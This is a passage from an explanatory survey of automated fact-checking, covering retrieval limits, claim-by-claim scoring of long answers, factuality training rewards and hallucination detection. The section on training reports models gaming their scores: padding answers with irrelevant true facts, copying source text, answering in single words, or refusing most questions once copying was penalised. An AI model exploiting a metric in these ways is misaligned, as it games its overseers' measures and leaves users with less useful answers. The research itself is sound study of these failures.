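For AVeriTeC, missing pages were more clearly the problem. Annotators cited web pages for 99 claims, but only 39 of those claims had every cited page in their archive, and a single search gave the judge something from every cited page for only six. The system may have found other good sources, though, and even among the 39 claims with every cited page in the archive, the number of correct verdicts fell from 26 to 13.

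### How much perfect evidence helps

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (August 2026) conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. They used AVeriTeC and three other datasets: SciFact, which has biomedical claims; ClimateFEVER, which has climate claims to check against Wikipedia; and ClimateCheck, which has social media posts about the climate to check against 394,269 scientific abstracts. When they replaced the passages from a keyword search with the annotators' evidence, the accuracy of two Llama models rose by 14 to 22 points.

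This is compatible with the finding that 33 of 34 wrong abstentions happened with complete evidence. Usmanova and colleagues measured how many more verdicts are right when a system gets perfect evidence, and the 33 abstentions are among the errors that remain even then. The AVeriTeC results in the table above show both effects. Of 100 claims, the system got 36 right when it had to search the archives and 65 right when it was given the annotators' answers. Better evidence can therefore add up to 29 correct verdicts, but 35 claims are still wrong, and more searching can't fix most of them.

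Neither study measures the value of better searching alone. The annotators had usually read a fact-check before writing their answers, so an answer may state in one sentence what a reader would otherwise have to work out from a long web page. Some of the gain from "perfect evidence" comes from the evidence being easier to interpret.

Usmanova and colleagues also tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on small samples of 63 AVeriTeC claims and 55 ClimateCheck claims. They kept the model and the instructions the same and changed only the evidence.

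| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC accuracy | ClimateCheck accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the claim | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Passages from one keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Passages from up to two rounds of search | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| The annotators' evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On AVeriTeC, the model did far worse with poor evidence than with none. A likely reason is that it based its verdict on the passages instead of what it had learned in training, so irrelevant passages led it to the wrong label. Even with the annotators' evidence, it judged only four more of the 63 AVeriTeC claims correctly than with no evidence. A second round of searching helped on only one of the two datasets, which fits the weak results for elaborate search with the smaller model. The test used keyword search, a crude way to find evidence, so it doesn't show how the model would do with a good search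 engine.

The model may have scored 81.0% without evidence because it had learned facts about these claims in training, possibly from the fact-checks themselves. It could also have predicted many of the labels from the wording. On ClimateCheck, a simple program that looked only at the words in each claim got 60.2% right, while two leading systems from the 2025 contest, which did search for evidence, got 37.0% and 39.7%. The program had only learned which kinds of wording tended to go with which label, so a high score on such a dataset is weak evidence that a system can check facts.

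The ranking of systems also changes from one dataset to another. One of the two contest systems had a macro-F1 of 0.70 on SciFact and 0.31 on ClimateCheck. Posts with slang and hashtags share few words with scientific abstracts, which makes the right abstract hard to find. Usmanova and colleagues warn against treating gaps of less than about five points as real, because some of the human labels are doubtful.

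### Missing and leaked evidence

All these tests assume that the evidence exists somewhere. But Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) point out in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* that misinformation often appears when reliable information is scarce, so nobody may have published anything that contradicts it. Suppose a rumour says that a town's tap water made 40 people ill last night. A journalist can phone the hospital and the water company, but a program that only searches published text finds nothing to refute the rumour.

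Once the journalist publishes a fact-check, the same program can find it and answer "refuted", but it is only repeating the journalist's conclusion. If a dataset includes such articles as evidence, a system can get a high score by finding fact-checks rather than checking claims itself. Glockner and colleagues therefore require evidence that is sufficient to refute the claim and does not come from an existing fact-check. None of the datasets they surveyed met both requirements.

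AVeriTeC accepts only evidence published before the claim, and a second annotator confirms that the evidence is sufficient. The rule on dates is hard to enforce. In the 2024 contest, an error in date formats let some pages published after the claims, including fact-checks, into the collection for the newest 1,215 claims. The winner scored 64% on those claims and 61% on the 1,000 that the error didn't affect. Schlichtkrull and colleagues doubt that the leak mattered much, since one system that used Google instead of the collection also did better on the newer claims.

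Dates can't stop a model from remembering a fact-check it read in training. Cao and colleagues checked for this by separately scoring the 22 image-and-text claims from after January 2025, when the training data for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model used by the winning system, ended. The system scored 72.7% on these claims and 53.3% on the older ones. If memory were helping, the system should have done better on the older claims, but 22 claims are too few to settle the question.

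Evidence can still be missing after filtering, because fact-checkers do more than look up contradicting statements. They consulted experts for 37.6% of the claims that the organisers added to AVeriTeC in 2024. They also refute claims by tracing them to an unreliable source. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, the judge had evidence that four claims came from satirical or fabricated news, but answered that the passages didn't show whether the events had happened. This was strictly correct, since a satirist could describe a real event by accident. A fact-checker would still call the claim false, because the unreliable source was the only reason to believe it. Developers could tell a judge to accept this reasoning, but the system would also need to find a claim's original source.

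### Chatbots and curated evidence

Outside a test, someone who asks a chatbot about a politician's statement doesn't mind if the answer comes from an existing fact-check. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. The models did poorly on their own, and versions that reasoned at length before answering were barely better. Web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles were online. When the researchers gave the models PolitiFact's own summaries, macro-F1 rose by 233% on average.

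This is a strong argument for connecting chatbots to a collection of fact-checks when people ask about well-known claims. The argument is much weaker for new claims, since the summaries contained the journalists' conclusions. Stronger models with better search tools have come out since the study, so the gap between web search and curated evidence may now be smaller.

### Altered evidence and other languages

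Evidence on the open web may also be incomplete, altered or in a language the model reads badly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tested two small models on 190 claims in each of four languages. The evidence for each claim was its fact-checking article, after another model had removed sentences that gave away the verdict. With this evidence, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.0% in English, 70.5% in German, 24.7% in Greek and 17.9% in Romanian. Qwen 2.5 7B did worse in English (58.4%) but better in Greek (46.8%) and Romanian (34.2%).

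Translating the claims into English raised Llama's accuracy to 64.2% for Greek and 50.5% for Romanian. This is an easy improvement, but it doesn't close the gap with English. The claims also differed between languages, so the figures don't isolate the effect of language. Shah counted only "refuted" as a correct verdict, so a program that refuted every claim would have scored 100%. The low scores in Greek and Romanian could partly reflect a tendency to abstain when the text is hard to read.

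Shah then damaged the evidence in four ways, affecting either 40% or 70% of the targeted sentences. At the 40% level, deleting the sentences most similar to the claim lowered Llama's accuracy in English from 80.0% to 55.8%. Changing important details in those sentences lowered it to 22.1%, and to 16.8% at the 70% level. In German, replacing sentences with random ones lowered accuracy by less than four points, while changing details lowered it by 40. Changing details lowers accuracy more because an altered sentence still looks like the best evidence available, whereas a model can ignore an irrelevant one.

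Some of these wrong verdicts are accurate readings of false evidence. If someone changes "no confirmed cases" to "three confirmed cases" in a passage, a model that relies only on that passage should classify a claim of three cases as supported. The verdict is grounded but false, like the chatbot's answer from the leaflet with the misprinted date. To avoid this kind of error, the checker has to compare the passage with other sources or know which publishers to trust, because reading the passage more accurately won't help. It also needs a reason to doubt a passage that seems to answer the question.

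## Can a long answer be scored claim by claim?

The systems described so far check one claim at a time, but people often ask chatbots for longer answers. A short biography can contain 30 or 40 claims, some right and some wrong, so a single verdict on the whole text would be of little use. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) established what is now the usual approach. A program splits the text into atomic claims, each with one piece of information, checks every claim separately and reports the share that pass.

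### From a paragraph to a score

Suppose a chatbot writes this about an invented engineer:

"Ada Brandt was born in Marren in 1902. She was one of the first women in Norway to qualify as an engineer. She designed the Marren footbridge, which opened in 1931. It is as graceful as a heron."

According to the local archives, Brandt was the third woman in Norway to qualify, and the bridge opened in 1933. The rest of the paragraph is correct. A program splits the paragraph into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, drops any that evidence can't settle, and checks the others.

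| Claim after splitting | Claim after rewriting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Brandt was born in Marren. | No change | Supported |
| Ada Brandt was born in 1902. | No change | Supported |
| She was the first woman in Norway to qualify as an engineer. | Ada Brandt was the first woman in Norway to qualify as an engineer. | Unsupported |
| She designed the Marren footbridge. | Ada Brandt designed the Marren footbridge. | Supported |
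| It opened in 1931. | The Marren footbridge opened in 1931. | Unsupported |
| It is as graceful as a heron. | Dropped as an opinion | None |

Three of the five checkable claims pass, which gives a score of 60%. But the program dropped the words "one of" when it split the text, which turned the chatbot's true statement into the false claim that Brandt was the first woman to qualify. Without that mistake, the score would be 80%.

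*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a program that looks for faulty splits. It checks that every name, place, date and number in the original sentence appears in at least one claim, because losing one such detail can reverse a verdict. If a detail is missing, the program adds it to the claim closest in meaning. It would probably miss the mistake about Brandt, though, since "one of" is neither a name nor a date. Asking a language model to repair its own split is riskier, because it can create new faulty claims while fixing the old ones.

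The same text can also get different scores depending on how finely the program splits it. If the program kept "Ada Brandt designed the Marren footbridge, which opened in 1931" in one piece, the wrong date would make the whole claim false, and a paragraph that should score 80% would score 3 out of 4, or 75%. If it instead added "Ada Brandt was a person" and "The Marren footbridge is a bridge", the score would be 6 out of 7, or 86%.

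### How much an answer should contain

FActScore measures precision. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

precision = S / T

A model's score is its average precision over the questions it answers, so a model can score well by saying little or refusing difficult questions. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They recommend reporting the share of questions refused and the average number of facts per answer alongside the score.

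SAFE, a method that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, also rewards an answer for containing enough facts. Nobody can list every fact that belongs in a good answer to an open question, so the person running the test chooses a number K of supported facts that counts as enough. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, use the same formulas:

recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

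If the evidence supports none of the claims, F1@K is 0. The table compares a short, cautious answer with a long one with 12 unsupported claims.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims (T) | 8 | 40 |
| Supported claims (S) | 8 | 28 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| F1@K with K = 11 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| F1@K with K = 12 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| F1@K with K = 32 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

The short answer scores higher on precision and on F1@K for any K up to 11, while the long answer scores higher on F1@K from 12 upwards. Song and colleagues used values in both ranges, setting K to the median number of claims that models made in response to each type of prompt. This was 11 for a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations and 32 for a set of detailed factual questions.

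A high K also rewards guessing. As long as an answer has fewer than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (T + K)

Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being right is more than half the current score. The short answer scores 0.40 at K = 32, so adding any guess with a better than 20% chance of being right would raise its expected score.

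If K is a median, an answer's score also depends on which other models were tested. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that changing the group of models could move F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Researchers also define the median differently. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) counts only supported claims, while Song and colleagues count all claims. The difference can be large. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, a small Llama model made 27.6 claims per biography, of which 12.0 were supported.

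*Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes replacing K with a list of important facts, which a program extracts from documents it finds for the question. A biography of Mary I that left out how she became queen would then lose marks, however many other facts it contained. But the quality of the list depends on the search, and someone still has to decide which facts are important. These problems don't arise when a user supplies the facts that a text must include. For that case, *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) sets K to the number of facts on the user's list.

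### Comparing the scores with human judgements

Min and colleagues tested their method on biographies of 183 people written by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, three systems of the time, of which only PerplexityAI could search the web. Software split each biography into facts, freelancers corrected the split, and others checked every fact against Wikipedia. This cost about $4 per biography. When two people checked the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the system. Precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

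Min and colleagues then replaced the freelancers with a program and reported an error of less than 2 percentage points. They got an error that low only by using different versions of the program for different systems. One version was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. Another, which used ChatGPT to judge the facts, was off by 0.8 points for PerplexityAI, but by 5.1 for InstructGPT and 6.8 for ChatGPT. Without a human score to compare against, someone testing a new model can't tell which version to trust, so Min and colleagues suggest trying both.

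A checker can also get the average right while misjudging many individual claims. Suppose 60 of an answer's 100 claims are true, and a checker rejects 10 of the true ones and accepts 10 of the false ones. It correctly scores the answer at 60%, but 20 of its verdicts are wrong. Something similar happened in the 2023 test. ChatGPT made fewer mistakes on individual facts than a small Llama model did, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported facts, so its totals were too high. The Llama model's mistakes largely cancelled out. A checker like that can be used to rank models, but readers can't rely on it to find which sentences to doubt.

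FActScore also gives every claim equal weight. A wrong birth year lowers the score as much as a false accusation of murder, so two answers with the same precision could do very different amounts of harm.

SAFE extended the method beyond biographies. It rewrites vague claims, removes any it considers irrelevant to the question and searches Google up to five times for each remaining claim. Song and colleagues criticise its developers for evaluating it only on FActScore's biographies, and found that the relevance check sometimes removed claims worth checking. SAFE also extracted trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number", and turned one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place". *Core* (2024) warns that a model can exploit this weakness by making vague statements that are almost certain to be true, or by repeating its safest facts in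 different words. It proposes counting only claims that are informative and don't repeat each other.

### Which claims to extract

Song and colleagues' VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, ignoring advice, opinions and fiction. It defines a verifiable claim as a description of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, such as the time and place. A language model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after it, so it can immediately replace "she" with a name. The program then uses each claim as a Google query, and a model decides whether the top ten results support it.

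Three people compared lists of claims from VeriScore and SAFE and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE because, to save time and money, Song and colleagues left out its relevance check, which would have removed some of the claims people disliked.

A low VeriScore doesn't necessarily mean that an answer contains many falsehoods, because the "unsupported" label covers both claims that the search results contradict and claims they don't settle. When people checked 320 claims against the search results, they found that the results supported 55% and contradicted only 2.8%. The rest were unsettled, often because a claim was too vague or because no result mentioned part of it.

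Amatya and colleagues rechecked VeriScore in 2026 by having two people independently label the same 300 claims. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Scores also varied for reasons unrelated to the answers. Running the program twice on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web results lowered precision by about 20 points for models that answered at length.

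### Trained splitters and whole sentences

*FActScore* and *VERISCORE* mostly rely on written instructions to a general language model to split text into claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small Llama model to do this. For each sentence, the model picks out the checkable part, makes it understandable on its own, notes any relationships such as cause or comparison, and then writes the claims. It first learned from examples written by a model about 50 times its size. In a second stage, it earned rewards for correct formatting, for claims that led a separate checker to the right verdict, and for meeting a list of quality standards.

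With the trained splitter, macro-F1 averaged 71.8% across six tests, compared with 69.8% with VeriScore's instructions and 65.5% with FActScore's. The trained splitter produced an average of 8.1 claims per text, about as many as VeriScore, while FActScore produced 22.9. FActScore's approach was the least accurate of the three and also required the most checking, because each claim needs its own search and verdict. The trained splitter's average was only slightly higher than VeriScore's, and it came first on only some of the tests.

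The quality standards were necessary. When Magomere and colleagues rewarded the untrained model only for correct formatting and verdicts, it wrote fewer, broader claims and did worse on an unfamiliar set of answers than it had before training. Broad claims make errors easy to miss. An earlier trained system that produced fewer than two claims per answer caught only 8% of the unsupported answers in one test.

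*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) leaves most sentences whole. Its program draws a graph of each sentence, with a point for every person, place, date or other entity and a line between two points if the sentence states a connection. For the sentence about the footbridge, one line would connect Brandt to the bridge and another the bridge to 1931. This graph is small and in one piece, so a model would check the whole sentence at once. If a graph is in several pieces, or if two of its points are more than three lines apart, the model checks each connection separately. It then rewrites any undecided parts as new claims and searches again. The model always receives the full sentence, so the phrase "one of the first" would not be lost.

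When all three methods used GPT-4o mini, ElementCheck needed 21 searches and 26 model calls per answer, compared with 34 and 45 for VeriScore and 94 and 125 for SAFE. Wang and colleagues compared accuracy on 2,468 sentences, giving supported and unsupported sentences equal weight, so that guessing would score 50%. ElementCheck scored 73.8% and VeriScore 74.4%, which isn't a significant difference. When the methods also had to distinguish refuted sentences from those with too little evidence, ElementCheck scored 57.1% and VeriScore 51.8%.

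The second search seems to matter more than the graph. In a version of ElementCheck without the graph rule, searching again raised the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16% to 52%. The graph mainly saves money by reducing how often the program searches again. It was less than one percentage point better than sentence length or random choice at picking which sentences to check more closely.

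### One agent for the whole answer

Checking each claim separately wastes searches, since claims about the same person often need the same page. *VeriFastScore* (2025) speeds up VeriScore by training one model to extract and check claims together, but it still collects all the evidence beforehand. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a single agent to manage the entire job. The agent lists the claims, groups those about the same subject and rates its confidence in each. If it is highly confident about a whole group, it gives verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches, writes a short note on what it found and uses the note for every claim in the group.

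The agent might put Brandt's birthplace, birth year and qualification in one group and the bridge's designer and opening date in another. Two searches could then be enough for all five claims. Zheng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write 1,447 worked examples to teach a small model this routine. They gave Claude the correct verdicts for these examples, but the small model checks new answers without them.

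The table shows results on two sets of answers. False support is the share of unsupported claims that a method accepted as supported, so lower is better.

| Method | Searches per answer | Macro-F1, VeriFastScore data | Macro-F1, FaStFact-Bench | False support, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 63.4% | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 63.4% | 60.9% | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 70.6% | 65.0% | 36.3% |
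| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 65.1% | 72.2% | 42.1% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 73.4% | 74.1% | 35.9% |

EAVer had the highest macro-F1 on both sets with about a fifth as many searches as VeriFastScore. The FaStFact-Bench result is more meaningful because people labelled those claims, whereas VeriScore labelled the VeriFastScore data. But EAVer accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Claude came within two points of EAVer without searching, which suggests that a strong model's own knowledge can make up for much of the missing evidence, at least on these questions.

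The agent's confidence is an imperfect guide to when it should search. Its verdicts were right for 85% of the claims it was highly confident about, so skipping the search for these lets some errors through. It did worst on medium-confidence claims (67%), even though it searched for evidence on them. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". A broad search finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and a model can easily confuse the two dates.

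### Checking against a supplied document

Checking is simpler when the user supplies the source, for example by asking for a summary of a report. A program can then use an entailment judge, a model that estimates whether one text follows from another. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge called MiniCheck, which takes the source passages and one sentence of the answer and returns the probability that the passages support the sentence. The sentence counts as supported if the probability reaches a chosen threshold, and the answer's score is the share of its sentences that are supported.

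The FACTS Grounding test, described earlier, is stricter, since a single unsupported informative claim fails the whole answer. Suppose each claim in an answer independently has a 95% chance of being supported. The average share of supported claims is 95% whatever the answer's length, but an answer with 10 claims passes only about 60% of the time, and one with 20 claims passes about 36% of the time. The strict rule suits someone who will use a summary without reading the original, because they could end up relying on the one figure that was invented.

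Neither rule protects against errors in the source, so a summary can be fully grounded and still wrong, like the chatbot's answer from the misprinted leaflet.

### Misleading texts made of true claims

Adding up verdicts assumes that a text is as true as its parts, which can be wrong even for a single sentence. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A program that splits this sentence in two could confirm that he won and that he had this reputation. Neither fact shows that the victory strengthened his reputation, so that part of the claim would go unchecked.

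Sometimes readers make the misleading connection themselves. Suppose a chatbot writes, "The Marren footbridge opened in 1933. The town closed it in 1934. Ada Brandt left Norway that year and never designed another bridge." Readers will probably conclude that she built a bad bridge and left in disgrace. In fact, she left in January to become a professor abroad, and the town closed the bridge in October because a ship had hit it. Every sentence is true, so the answer gets a precision of 100%. Min and colleagues acknowledge that FActScore may be unsuitable for texts with implicit deception.

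*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces a test for this weakness called MontageLie. Each claim in its texts agrees with a source, but the claims are misleading when read together. A checker that only adds up verdicts on separate claims has no basis for rejecting such a text.

Some newer methods deal with part of the problem. The splitter by Magomere and colleagues records relationships such as cause and time order before it separates the claims, so it could preserve "solidified" as something to check. ElementCheck keeps the whole sentence, although Wang and colleagues say it only partly handles meaning that depends on several sentences. Neither would help much with Brandt's supposed disgrace, because no sentence mentions it. A checker would have to treat the conclusion readers are likely to draw as another claim, as a fact-checker can do with a shop's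 selective sales figures.

### Training models on the score

Developers can also use these scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model can then learn to exploit any fault in the scoring.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw this in early experiments at Meta. Rewarding precision alone encouraged short answers with little detail. Rewarding detail as well left another loophole. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration lawyer, said that it had few details about his work, and then listed a large number of correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues therefore combined three terms:

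reward = S / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × B

The first term is close to precision, and the second grows with the number of supported claims, but by less for each additional claim. B is 1 if another language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control the influence of detail and overall quality. Chen and colleagues also made VeriScore fast enough for training by running many steps at once, which cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds. They report that precision rose by an average of 23.1 percentage points on six tests and that answers contained 23% more supported claims.

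Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this and four other training methods. On a common set of tests with a small Llama model, none improved substantially on the starting model. The reward from Chen and colleagues produced one small but significant gain, from 0.325 to 0.342 in F1@20 on biographies, counting only relevant claims. These results show that the large published gains are hard to obtain, but they don't refute the original result, because Amatya and colleagues used a smaller training budget than the original papers did. When they repeated the Meta experiment in its original setup, they ran only a tenth as many training steps.

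They also found that the reward still rose when a model added true but irrelevant claims. Such claims appeared in 36% of the biographies written by the model trained on this reward, but other models that wrote at length added them at least as often, so the training may not have caused them. Training with a method designed around short questions produced a clearer case of exploitation, in which the model learned to answer almost everything in a word or a brief sentence. When only relevant claims were counted, that model's precision on biographies rose from 0.28 to 0.37, but its F1@20 fell from 0.33 to 0.04.

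Rewards for grounding have a different loophole, because a sentence copied from the source is almost always supported by it. In human-labelled answers, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of those they copied. Pham and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to maximise the share of sentences that MiniCheck classified as supported. They also tried adding a penalty for drifting from the original model or for copying.

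| Training | Sentences accepted | Text copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Match with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Grounding reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The grounding score rose every time, but the answers matched the reference answers less well. The penalty for copying led the model to decline most questions and write empty sentences, such as "The song was released" when asked about a song.

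Pham and colleagues then rewarded a sentence only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, it added something to the question, and the passages supported it. They also rewarded each sentence separately, so a good sentence couldn't earn credit for a copied one next to it. They tested four models on five sets of questions. In the median case, the share of unsupported sentences among those the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. However, two language models that compared whole answers rated the trained models' answers only about as good as those from models without this training.

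## Can errors be detected without outside evidence?

Checking every claim in a long answer against the web is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for warning signs that don't require a search. Some methods examine the language model that wrote the text, because a model may behave differently when it is guessing. Others use only the text's style, its source or the way it spreads.

### Asking the same question several times

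The probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens can show when it is guessing. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Lionel Messi is a". A model trained on a lot of text about Messi gives "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", no profession is much more probable than the others, and whichever one the model picks is likely to be wrong. A low probability is a warning sign, but users of commercial chatbots often can't see the probabilities. They can still ask the question again, and a model that is guessing will probably give a different answer.

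Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then 20 more versions of each. In their most accurate method, a language model judges whether each new version supports each sentence of the original passage. A sentence's score is the share of versions that don't support it. If 17 of the 20 versions give Leeds as a woman's birthplace and three give another city, the sentence "She was born in Leeds" scores 3/20, or 0.15.

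People found errors in 73% of the original sentences. When the researchers compared the passages with 20 new versions from GPT-3, the passages' average scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings, compared with at most 0.58 for scores based on GPT-3's own probabilities. Using only four new versions lowered the correlation to 0.76. The correlation was highest, at 0.86, when the researchers instead used outside evidence, the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article.

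### Semantic entropy

A program that compares exact wording would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by first grouping the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a language model decides. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, then

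semantic entropy = −Σ p_c × ln p_c

Suppose a model answers "When did the bridge open?" ten times. Six answers give 1913, three give 1931 and one gives 1915. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0. If all ten differ, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The standard method also uses the model's probabilities for each answer, but Farquhar and colleagues found that counting answers works about as well.

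The entropy in the example would be 0.90 whether the bridge opened in 1913, 1931 or some other year. The entropy shows that the model's answers vary, but not which is right. A system can use it to decide not to answer, but needs something else to find the correct date.

Researchers usually compare such methods by their AUROC, which is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The models were small or medium-sized ones from 2023, and the answers were about a sentence long.

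Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. The researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998, so the program put them in separate groups and gave a false warning.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, which change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick tokens. For example, when asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a wrong one. The researchers say the method doesn't help when a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time.

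### Reading a model's activations

Generating ten extra answers costs about ten times as much as generating one. A probe avoids most of this cost. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that turns such a list, h, into an estimated probability of error:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight in w, sums the results and adds a constant b. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on text they have already labelled as right or wrong. The probe doesn't look anything up when it runs, but its training labels often depend on outside evidence.

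Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, use probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. They chose these because a name occupies particular tokens, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence. To get labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for the names, dates and other details in thousands of answers. In a test of this labelling with planted errors, Claude caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

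They also trained a version of the probe with small adapters inside the language model. This improves detection but can change what the model writes, so they added a penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on long factual answers. The last column gives the share of invented details that each method catches when it wrongly flags 10% of the genuine ones.

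| Method | AUROC | Invented details caught |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, adapted to long answers | 0.71 | 39% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

The probes did equally well on medical questions from a collection outside their training data. But they can miss errors that connect real things wrongly, such as a sentence that credits a real bridge to the wrong engineer, because such a sentence may contain no invented name.

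Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model's activations could detect errors in another model's text, with an AUROC usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found that the largest model was typically the best detector, whichever model had written the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also concludes that detection doesn't require the activations of the model that wrote the text. Part of a probe's signal must therefore come from processing the finished text with a model that has some knowledge of the subject. A high score is a reason to suspect an error, but it doesn't prove that the writing model represented the statement as false, which a test of honesty would need to show.

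### Comparing methods for long answers

Most commercial chatbots don't give users access to activations, so users have to rely on sampling. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared sampling methods on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each answer, the researchers generated ten more versions, then used a language model to check the original answer's claims against Wikipedia.

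The simplest method splits the original answer into claims and estimates how strongly each new version supports each claim. A second method collects the claims from all the versions and builds a graph that links each claim to the versions supporting it. Claims that are more central in the graph get higher confidence. A third method turns each claim into a question, asks the model that question several times and compares the answers, as Farquhar and colleagues did for biographies. The table gives the range across the five models, using the best variant of each method. The last column is for an answer with 25 claims.

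| Method | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | Extra model outputs per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each claim with the new versions | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 |
| Graph of claims and versions | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 |
| Ask a question about each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 |
| Compare each sentence with the new versions | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 | 10 |

The simplest way of checking claims was about as good as the graph and needed roughly a third as many outputs. Five new versions were nearly as useful as ten. Asking questions did badly, partly because many questions have several right answers. In the researchers' example, the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" She is also a comedian and a writer, so different answers don't indicate an error.

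These scores are too low to rely on for a single claim, but they can help with editing. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the least certain half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of 100 claims, that would remove about 23 false ones and 27 true ones, leaving about 45 true and 5 false.

The researchers warn that an edited answer may sound more confident and that readers can no longer see which claims were doubtful. The scores work better for ranking claims than for estimating probabilities, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean a claim has an 80% chance of being true. For the science and geography questions, the researchers chose the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles, so the methods may work differently on obscure subjects.

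### When a model is consistently wrong

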